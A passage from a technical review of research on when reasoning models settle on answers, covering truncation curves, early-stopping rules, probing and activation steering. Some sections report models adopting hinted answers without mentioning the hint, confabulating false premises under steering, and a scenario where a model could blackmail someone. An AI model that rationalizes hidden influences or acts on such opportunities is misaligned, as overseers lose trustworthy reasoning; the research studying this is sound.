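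| Problem set and model | Hindsight: tokens used (%) | Three agree: tokens used (%) | Three agree: accuracy change (points) | Two agree: tokens used (%) | Two agree: accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 45 | −9.2 | 30 | −13.7 |
| Hard, Concise-9B | 56 | 62 | −6.7 | 43 | −12.3 |
| Confirmation, Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 56 | −2.4 | 40 | −4.5 |
| Confirmation, Concise-9B | 49 | 75 | −1.5 | 59 | −3.4 |

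In the first row, waiting for three matching answers used almost exactly as many tokens as stopping with hindsight, but lost 9.2 points of accuracy. The rule must have stopped some traces before their answers had settled and let others continue long afterwards. More than half of the base model's reasoning came after the settling point, but this simple rule could not remove it without losing accuracy.

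Lorup also searched the trace for explicit statements of the answer, such as "the answer is", and found the first one from which all of them gave the final answer. Only 8% of the base model's reasoning on the hard set came after that statement, compared with 54% after the settling point. Lorup takes this to mean that the model would give its final answer when cued long before it writes that answer as a conclusion. But the model may use much of the text in between to derive that answer.

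#### What retraining removed

To make Concise-9B, Lorup had the base model attempt each training problem four times within 8,000 tokens, kept the two shortest correct attempts, and trained the model on them. In a small share of the training examples, the model instead read its four attempts and worked out the answer again. Lorup ran the whole process twice.

On 8,983 new problems, Concise-9B used about two thirds of the base model's tokens and scored 82.0%, compared with the base model's 82.2%. On the hard and confirmation sets together, reasoning fell by 51% after the settling point and by 12% before it, and 86% of the total reduction came from the later part. Short traces could distort this share because they count as having no text after settling. When Lorup included only problems on which both models finished naturally and wrote at least 4,096 tokens, the share was 93%.

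Concise-9B seems to reach some answers faster than the base model, as well as stopping sooner. If Lorup had cut off the base model's reasoning at the length Concise-9B used on each hard problem, the base model would have solved a predicted 866. Concise-9B solved 930. Part of that 64-problem gap arises because models tend to do better when their reasoning ends naturally than when it is cut off, but fresh samples from the base model beat the same prediction by only 9 to 32 problems.

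Concise-9B's disadvantage appeared when Lorup raised the limit for unfinished traces from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens. The base model solved 32 more hard problems, and Concise-9B solved 11 more. Concise-9B ended up 25 problems behind (95% interval 1 to 49), and 15 of the 25 were in competition mathematics.

The base model's extra successes came from traces whose forced answers were still wrong at 32,000 tokens. Those answers had not settled, so these losses don't show that reasoning after the settling point was useful. Retraining apparently cut some of the model's reasoning on problems it had not yet solved, along with its rechecking of problems it had. This may be because every training example ended within 8,000 tokens, so none included a very long search.

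How much reasoning can be removed also varies by model. When Lorup applied the same training to Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much shorter traces, token use fell by only 1–4%.

### Why early agreement is a poor guide

The rule in Lorup's test comes from *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025). According to the preprint's abstract, models working on mathematics typically reach their final answers after 60% of the reasoning steps. In the detailed results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, answers seem to settle later than that. They most often settled around 80% of the way through the trace on GSM8K and MATH-500, and around 90% on AIME and GPQA. The average could still be 60% if enough traces settled much earlier, but the abstract of the published version drops the figure. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, most answers settled almost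 immediately.

Liu and Wang forced an answer after every sentence and stopped the reasoning once ten answers in a row matched. They also trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether the answer had settled. The table shows how the two methods did with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Questions | Full accuracy (%) | Ten matching: accuracy (%) | Ten matching: tokens saved (%) | Trained network: accuracy (%) | Trained network: tokens saved (%) |
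|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.0 | 38.4 | 37 | 38.0 | 48 |
| GSM8K | 89.4 | 87.6 | 18 | 86.8 | 33 |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 55.0 | 75 | 90.0 | 17 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 14.1 | 77 | 30.3 | 18 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 82 | not tested | not tested |

On MATH-500, a typical answer settled about four fifths of the way through the trace, so a safe method could save only about a fifth of it. The trained network saved 17% and lost one point. The matching rule saved 75%, so it usually stopped long before the answer had settled; ten sentences are a small part of a 2,000-token trace.

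On Natural Questions, stopping early raised accuracy, and Liu and Wang give examples in which later reasoning replaced a correct answer. In one doubtful example, the question asked for the king of Kalinga in the Mauryan period, and the dataset's answer is Ashoka. The model considered Ashoka but rejected him because he was the Mauryan emperor who conquered Kalinga. That looks like a sensible objection, though the answer the model chose instead was counted as wrong.

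Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut traces at fixed points instead of using a stopping rule. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on MATH-500, then added a cue beginning "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer." Of the answers that were correct after the full trace, over 90% were still correct with 75% of the trace, about three quarters with 50% and nearly half with 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little to correctness. Yet about a quarter of the correct answers depended on the second half of the reasoning, which is a large share. Fixed fractions also can't be used to decide when to stop a model mid-trace, because the trace's full length isn't known until it ends.

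A pilot in Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *CALM*, used the same model on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. The researchers forced an answer after each step and waited for four identical answers in a row, which happened on 633 of 675 problems. On those 633 problems, 46.0% of the answers were correct at that point, and 56.4% were correct when the model finished its reasoning.

They then tried a gentler intervention, which let the model go on reasoning after four matching answers but banned the words "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". It saved about 20% of the remaining tokens in the pilot and left final accuracy about the same. Across four distilled models and five benchmarks, it saved 19–25% of all tokens, and average accuracy rose slightly on every model. So some of the text after early agreement is dispensable, but in the pilot the model still needed part of it to reach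 56.4% accuracy.

Hindsight can also make later reasoning look harmful when the problem is a token limit. In *Settle* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 85.6% on MATH-500 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. A hindsight rule that stopped each trace at the first point from which every forced answer was correct would have raised this to 94.4%. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, ordinary reasoning scored 94.0% and the hindsight rule 95.4%. The apparent benefit of stopping fell from 8.8 points to 1.4 once the model had more tokens to finish its reasoning.

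Zhou and colleagues found a similarly small benefit. Using the correct answers to choose the best stopping point for each trace would have raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1%. Stopping when forced answers agreed used slightly fewer tokens than this ideal method but scored 65.5%. Other signals do better in some tests, as DEER did in Mo and colleagues' tests, but not in all. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on five models and eight benchmarks and found that none was consistently best.

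### Models under a token limit

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that truncating reasoning affects some models far more than others. With 30% of their usual tokens, Grok 4.1 scored 80–90%, GPT-5.1 10–27% and DeepSeek-V3.2 7–47%. Each range covers different instructions about how to reason, such as in code or in plain language.

The experiment, however, set token limits on new runs instead of cutting saved traces. The researchers measured how many tokens each model normally used under each instruction, then ran it again with a limit of 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. They don't describe prompting the model to answer at the limit, so a model cut off partway through its reasoning may never have given an answer. That would count as a failure even if a forced answer at the same point would have been correct.

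This affects Su and colleagues' most striking result, in which DeepSeek-V3.2, given half its usual tokens, scored 17% when it reasoned freely and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. They suggest that an incomplete trace misleads the model. But the limit can also cut off a model that reasons first before it gives its answer, whereas little is lost if the answer comes first. According to the appendix, the problems come from AIME. The percentages fit a set of 30, which would make these scores 5 and 16 correct answers.

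The results are useful to anyone who has to run these models under a strict limit, but they are little help in determining when answers settle. Grok may have scored high because it reached its answers early, or because it usually writes a lot after stating them. Su and colleagues do not identify the cause.

### Training that moves the curve

A truncation curve can change without any change in the questions. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, trained models to give their usual answers from incomplete traces. They kept a frozen copy of each model, which wrote a full trace r and an answer y to a question x. The copy in training saw only the opening r̄ of that trace, cut at a random point, and learned to minimise

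L = KL( P_frozen(y | x, r) ‖ P_trained(y | x, r̄) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same. The training used only the model's own answers after full reasoning, not an answer key. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen3-4B before and after training, with a separate training run for each kind of problem. In Countdown problems, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Dolci is a collection of difficult mathematics problems.

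| Reasoning tokens allowed | GSM8K | Countdown | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0 → 22.7 | 11.7 → 27.2 | 8.9 → 9.9 |
| 128 | 26.3 → 63.5 | 26.0 → 35.1 | 9.3 → 11.8 |
| 512 | 83.2 → 92.1 | 60.3 → 63.2 | 11.5 → 15.5 |
| 2,048 | 93.6 → 93.8 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 17.2 → 19.9 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 → 93.6 | 84.9 → 81.3 | 34.2 → 24.2 |

The early part of the GSM8K curve rose sharply, by 37 points at 128 tokens. But the model's traces also became shorter, although the training wasn't designed to shorten them. The average correct trace on GSM8K fell from 783 tokens to 247, so 128 tokens went from about a sixth of a typical trace to about half. The change would be smaller if the curve were plotted against the share of the trace, as truncation curves usually are.

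On Countdown, accuracy at 32 tokens of reasoning more than doubled after training. Shorter traces can't explain this, because 32 tokens is less than 5% of a typical correct trace both before and after training. The model had learned to get more from almost no reasoning, though it also had up to 200 tokens for its answer and could have done some reasoning there. The reported gains may be slightly too high, because Silvestri and Cetin chose the best of four training checkpoints using the same problems on which they report accuracy.

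On Dolci, the trained model lost 10 points with the full 8,192 tokens. Like Concise-9B, it became more efficient but lost some of the gains from long reasoning on hard problems. The shape of a curve therefore depends on the model and its training, and a flat curve does not show that reasoning models in general gain little from their later steps.

### What the later steps may do

By definition, nothing after the settling point permanently changed the forced answer. This makes checking look more wasteful than it is. If a check finds a mistake and the model corrects its answer, the settling point moves to the correction, and the check counts as part of the reasoning that produced the answer. The only checks left after the settling point are those that found nothing. This doesn't show that the model should have skipped them, because there was no way to tell beforehand which checks would find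 a mistake.

Any value in checking must therefore come from the combined effect of all the checks. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer a reasoning trace proposes with the final one. The text after the first proposal took up 17–48% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Whether that gain justifies the extra tokens depends on how much a wrong answer matters. The checking was also poorly targeted, since models did more of it on easy problems than on hard ones.

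Zhou and colleagues tested error correction more directly by planting a mistake. At 90 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that an earlier step was wrong and giving an incorrect answer. The model was correct only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 94% of the time when it continued reasoning, about as often as without the planted sentence. Mo and colleagues found that later reasoning also corrected wrong answers in ordinary traces.

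Long reasoning can also look harmful in averages because traces drop out of the average when they finish. Among the same model's unfinished traces, accuracy fell by 8 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that the traces still running at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points, but losing the traces that finished in between, which were mostly correct, lowered the average by 16.8 points.

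Reasoning that doesn't change an answer can also show how far to trust it. Lorup tested a rule that accepts an answer if the last two forced answers in the trace match it, and otherwise has the model try the problem again. The rule got 1,979 of 2,310 problems right, compared with 1,984 for a method that always began with two attempts, and used a third fewer tokens than that method. Agreement late in the trace was informative enough to replace most of the second attempts. The same kind of agreement was a poor guide early in the trace, so the model had to keep reasoning before agreement became a useful sign of whether to trust the answer.

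Finally, the later steps may prepare the written reply. Most truncation studies record only a number or an option letter, but people often want an explanation too. In the *CALM* study, a large Qwen model graded the reasoning on a scale from 10 to 100. Full traces averaged 91.0 for completeness and 89.8 for justification. DEER's average accuracy was within about a point of full reasoning on all four of the main models, but the traces it cut short averaged only 78.5 for completeness and 76.3 for justification.

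Liu and Wang found less of a problem when they read R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's shortened traces on GPQA. They judged that the reasoning failed to support a correct answer in 3% of cases, apparently one in 33. However, their trained network tended to stop the reasoning late and had removed only 18% of the tokens.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, use the term "reasoning leakage" for cases where a model is made to stop reasoning early and continues reasoning in its reply. In the replies where Koh and colleagues found a second closing marker, the length of the text after that marker correlated at 0.71 with the length of the model's uninterrupted reply. The model seems to have finished its reasoning before writing its usual reply. A study that recorded whole replies, and had readers judge how well each one supported its answer, could measure how much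 of the reasoning after the settling point helps the model write a reply that supports its answer.

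## What flat and late-rising curves show about precommitment

If a model has precommitted to an answer, different reasoning would not have changed it. A truncation curve can't show whether this is the case. A researcher has to consider what else could produce a flat curve before inferring precommitment from it, and what else could produce a late-rising curve before inferring that the model had not precommitted.

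### Flat curves

A model that can reach an answer by two routes will give a flat curve. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models work on a problem directly from the question while also following the written steps, and that the two approaches converge in later layers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also cites evidence of redundant internal routes to the same conclusion. If a researcher deletes the trace, the direct route still supplies the answer. The model evidently didn't need the trace, but it may still have used it when it was there.

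In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in the reasoning of the instruction-tuned model Gemma 2 9B, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. When they changed a number or an arithmetic sign in its reasoning on grade-school problems, the model ended with a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. When they changed a number on harder arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it did so 64.5% of the time. Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. But the model could redo the calculation as it continued, so its recoveries don't show that it had settled on the answer beforehand.

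A curve can also be flat when the model really checks its first guess and the check confirms it. The forced answers would be the same if the check were only for show. The two cases differ only in whether the model would have changed its answer if the check had failed.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives an example of a default answer that a long reasoning trace only occasionally overturns. The question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and the correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and 9 of those 10 had thinking switched on.

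Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle predicted "walk" in five of six runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo takes this as a sign that reasoning can override the model's default answer at a late stage. However, the oracle answered "drive" in only three of those six runs even when its input included the recommendation, so it may have misread the activations.

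The cue can also produce a flat curve if it prompts the model to give a placeholder answer that happens to match its final answer. Such matches are most likely on multiple-choice questions.

### Late-rising curves

A late-rising curve often means that the model needed its reasoning. But the cue may have failed to draw out an answer the model already had, as probably happened with the distilled models that scored at chance on common-sense questions. Reading the activations doesn't always avoid this problem. When Jo asked the oracle "What answer is this model going to give?", it identified 2 of 16 recommendations to walk, even though its input included them. It identified 11 of the 16 when the question named both options.

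A late rise may also come from the model reading the answer off the end of the trace. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested small instruction-tuned models on grade-school arithmetic, and its results for Qwen2.5-1.5B give a three-point truncation curve. On problems it had solved, the model answered correctly 11% of the time with no reasoning, 40% with the trace cut just before the answer first appeared (about 80% of the way through), and 100% with the answer included. About two thirds of the rise (60 of 89 points) therefore came in roughly the last fifth of the trace.

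Some of that jump could reflect a final calculation, but when Liu kept the correct steps and replaced the answer with a wrong number, accuracy fell to 8% and the model copied the wrong number 92% of the time. The model could finish some of these problems from the earlier steps, but it usually copied the final number if one was given.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated the steps from the line that states the answer. Given worked solutions to grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 95% of the time when the steps were wrong and the last line was correct, but only 40% when the steps were correct and the last line was wrong. The larger Qwen2.5-32B copied a wrong last line in only about 1% of cases.

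These results concern how a model reads a finished trace. The earlier steps may still have helped it write the answer it later copies. Garcia found that models committed early in fewer than 5% of cases while generating their traces. A late jump caused by copying therefore shows where the answer first appears in the text, but not when the model worked it out.

Something in the prompt can also steer a trace towards an answer long before forced answers reveal it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong option. They chose 40 traces, each from a different question, that adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in longer and longer openings of each trace, and let the model continue 100 times from each point.

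The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, and no single sentence caused the rise. The word "Wait" was 30% less common when the model had a hint. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The share of forced answers that matched the hint could stay low through much of this process, even though the hint had made that answer more likely from the beginning.

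In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes could predict this kind of hint-driven reasoning before the model wrote anything, about as well as a language model that read the whole trace. But an outcome can be predictable without being precommitted. In the experiment by Macar and colleagues, the pasted text pushed the model towards the hinted answer even when the prompt contained no hint, so the answer depended on what the trace said.

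### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far a flat curve should change a researcher's mind. All the probabilities in this calculation are invented. Call a trace flat if every forced answer matches the final one. Before seeing the forced answers, the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the model was precommitted, which gives odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Then

odds after = odds before × P(flat, if precommitted) ÷ P(flat, if not precommitted)

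Suppose a precommitted model gives a flat trace 95% of the time. Suppose also that a model that hasn't precommitted gives one 90% of the time on easy questions, because it can answer them from any point in its reasoning, and 10% of the time on hard ones.

| Questions | P(flat, if precommitted) | P(flat, if not precommitted) | Ratio | Chance of precommitment after a flat trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
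| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Half easy, half hard | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 32% |
| Hard | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.50 | 70% |

On easy questions, a flat trace raises the chance of precommitment only from 20% to 21%, so it provides almost no evidence. A flat trace is much stronger evidence on hard questions, but only if few traces there are flat without precommitment. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-4B's answer never changed in 39% of traces. If 20% of all traces were precommitted and 95% of those were flat, precommitted traces would make up 19 of every 39 flat traces, or about half.

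A late-rising curve on a hard question would lower the chance of precommitment from 20% to about 1%, since a precommitted model produces one only 5% of the time and an uncommitted model 90%. This drop depends on a reliable cue: if the cue failed to draw out a precommitted answer 60% of the time, the chance would fall only to 14%.

### Finding the answer before the trace

A more direct test is to look for the answer inside the model before the reasoning begins, then try to change it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

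The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. The researchers randomly assigned the two answers to options (A) and (B), so a preference for one letter couldn't be mistaken for a preference for "yes".

They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no", and took the difference:

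w = (average activation before "yes") − (average activation before "no")

The probe scores a new question by how closely its activation points in the direction w. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures how well these scores separate "yes" from "no" answers, where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers also changed the reasoning in two ways for 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. They replaced it with an ellipsis, or had GPT-5 edit it to imply the opposite answer without stating it, a test similar to the added mistakes in the 2023 experiment. The table averages the published results over the five models.

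| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) | Probe AUC | Answer changed when reasoning removed (%) | Answer changed by contrary reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1 | 0.996 | 7 | 68 |
| Logical deduction | +10 | 0.748 | 6 | 32 |
| Social judgements | 0 | 0.996 | 1 | 18 |
| Sports | +9 | 0.910 | 24 | 36 |

The probes predicted the models' own answers, including their mistakes. On anachronisms, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right only 67% of the time after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer could not have scored that high.

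For anachronisms and social judgements, the probe was almost perfect, and removing the reasoning seldom changed the answer. Forced answering and decoding would both suggest precommitment on these tasks. But contrary reasoning changed 68% of the answers about anachronisms and only 18% of the social judgements, so most of the answers about anachronisms were present early but not fixed. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model will give them up when the reasoning supports a different answer.

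Logical deduction shows the opposite mismatch. Removing the reasoning changed only 6% of answers, but the probe predicted the answers much less well. The models may not have worked out the answer before the trace, but could do so when they had to give it. Or the probe may have missed an answer stored in a more complicated form. Either way, how often answers stayed the same without reasoning was a poor guide to what the probe could find before the trace.

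### Changing the answer by steering

Decoding shows that information about the answer is present, but the model might not use it. Steering tests this by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, pushing correct "yes" answers towards "no" and correct "no" answers towards "yes". They report that this reversed the answer in over half of cases.

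A model disrupted so much that it guesses will also get half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so changing half the answers could be a sign of disruption alone. The researchers therefore compared w with random directions of the same length at right angles to it. The random directions also changed answers, in some cases nearly half of them, but w always changed more. The difference was clearest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, where random directions had less effect.

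GPT-5-mini then classified the traces that led to a reversed answer. In confabulation, the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B originally judged "telling on people" inappropriate, but after steering it equated this with whistleblowing, called it commendable and judged it appropriate. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

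Cox and colleagues use confabulation to argue that steering did not just break the models' reasoning, since choosing a suitable false premise takes some skill. They use non-entailment to argue that steering did not work only by changing the text, since the text still supported the old answer. But in a third category, hallucination, the premises are false and the conclusion doesn't follow even from them. A random sample of 200 classified traces contained 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments. Hallucination became more common as the steering grew stronger, so the reasoning in much of the sample was probably damaged.

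The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer. In a non-entailment, it may have changed only the final choice between "yes" and "no" and not the reasoning. In a confabulation, it may have changed the reasoning, which then produced the answer. Neither explanation requires an early state that fixes the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may have acted directly on the answer tokens, and claim only that w is a meaningful direction, available before the reasoning starts, that can influence the answer.

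#### What steering adds and what it can distort

Even with this limitation, steering can show when a probe reads information that does not control the model's behaviour. Jia and Mu's probes predicted whether Gemma would follow an altered step, but 11,556 attempts to steer along a single probe direction did not change whether it did. The probes' accuracy also fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when the researchers corrected the labels, because the old labels had partly reflected the kind of alteration.

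Successful steering can also mislead, because it might change an answer through a process that plays no part in ordinary reasoning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that interventions commonly move activations outside the range the model naturally produces. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which an intervention succeeded through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, although researchers dispute how often this happens.

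*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a check on whether an intervention's effect comes from general disruption. Interventions at two adjacent token positions moved the activations about equally far from their natural range, but only the one at the first position had much effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain that effect.

#### Reasoning models

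Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probes were much weaker than in the instruction-tuned models except on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out their answers mostly within the trace and depend less on any early answer.

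The failure may instead come from the method. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left gpt-oss-20b out of their steering experiments. They thought it needed a different technique because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its internal networks. In two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, they could predict before the reasoning trace began whether the model would call a software tool, with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of questions.

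The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model, the questions and which way the steering pushed. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

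Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with thinking on than off. On one set of questions, full-strength steering made it call a tool in 62% of cases with thinking on and 29% with thinking off. The trace probably added to the effect by letting the model build a case for the new decision, since it should have made little difference if steering had affected only the final choice. These experiments show that early states can influence what reasoning models do, but Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept steering throughout the trace, so the experiments can't show that an early state was enough by itself.

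### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To show precommitment, a researcher needs evidence that the answer is present before the trace begins or early in it, that changing it there changes the final answer even after the intervention ends, and that reasoning against it doesn't change it. Forced answering can help show only the first. The table shows what should happen to the final answer if a researcher could alter the early state and the trace separately.

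| What the answer depends on | Early signal erased, trace kept | Early signal kept, trace removed | Early signal kept, trace argues for another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early state (precommitment) | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| The trace | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Either is enough | Stays | Stays | Depends on which the model favours |

Cox and colleagues ran the tests in the last two columns. Their results count against precommitment for most of the answers about anachronisms, and leave the social judgements as the best candidates for it. The test in the first column is missing. For that test, a researcher would erase the signal at the end of the prompt, make no further changes to the model, and use a probe to check that the signal was gone. The trace should be cut off before the answer appears in it, because otherwise the model could copy the answer.

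Another useful test would be to steer the model only at the end of the prompt, then let it write a full trace without further interference. If the model still gives the new answer after the full trace, the early state has a lasting influence. If the forced answer changes at first but returns to the original as the model reasons, the early answer was only a starting point. Steering only at the answer tokens would show how much of the published effect comes from changing the final choice directly.

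The contrary reasoning has to be something the model might have written. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces barely changed a model's decision in scenarios where it could blackmail someone. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when the model had generated them at that point. Crude edits can therefore make an answer look fixed when the model is only ignoring text that doesn't fit. Scalena and colleagues add that a model may be able to work around an edit without writing anything, so researchers should also test whether it can answer the question with no trace.

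Finally, testing whether a model's reasoning really checks its answer requires a fact that should change that answer. Jo came close to such a test by stating in some prompts that the car was parked in the user's driveway. Qwen3-8B still recommended walking in at least 85% of those runs, but it had that fact before it began reasoning. Inserting the fact partway through the trace, after the forced answers had settled on walking, would show whether the model could still change its answer.
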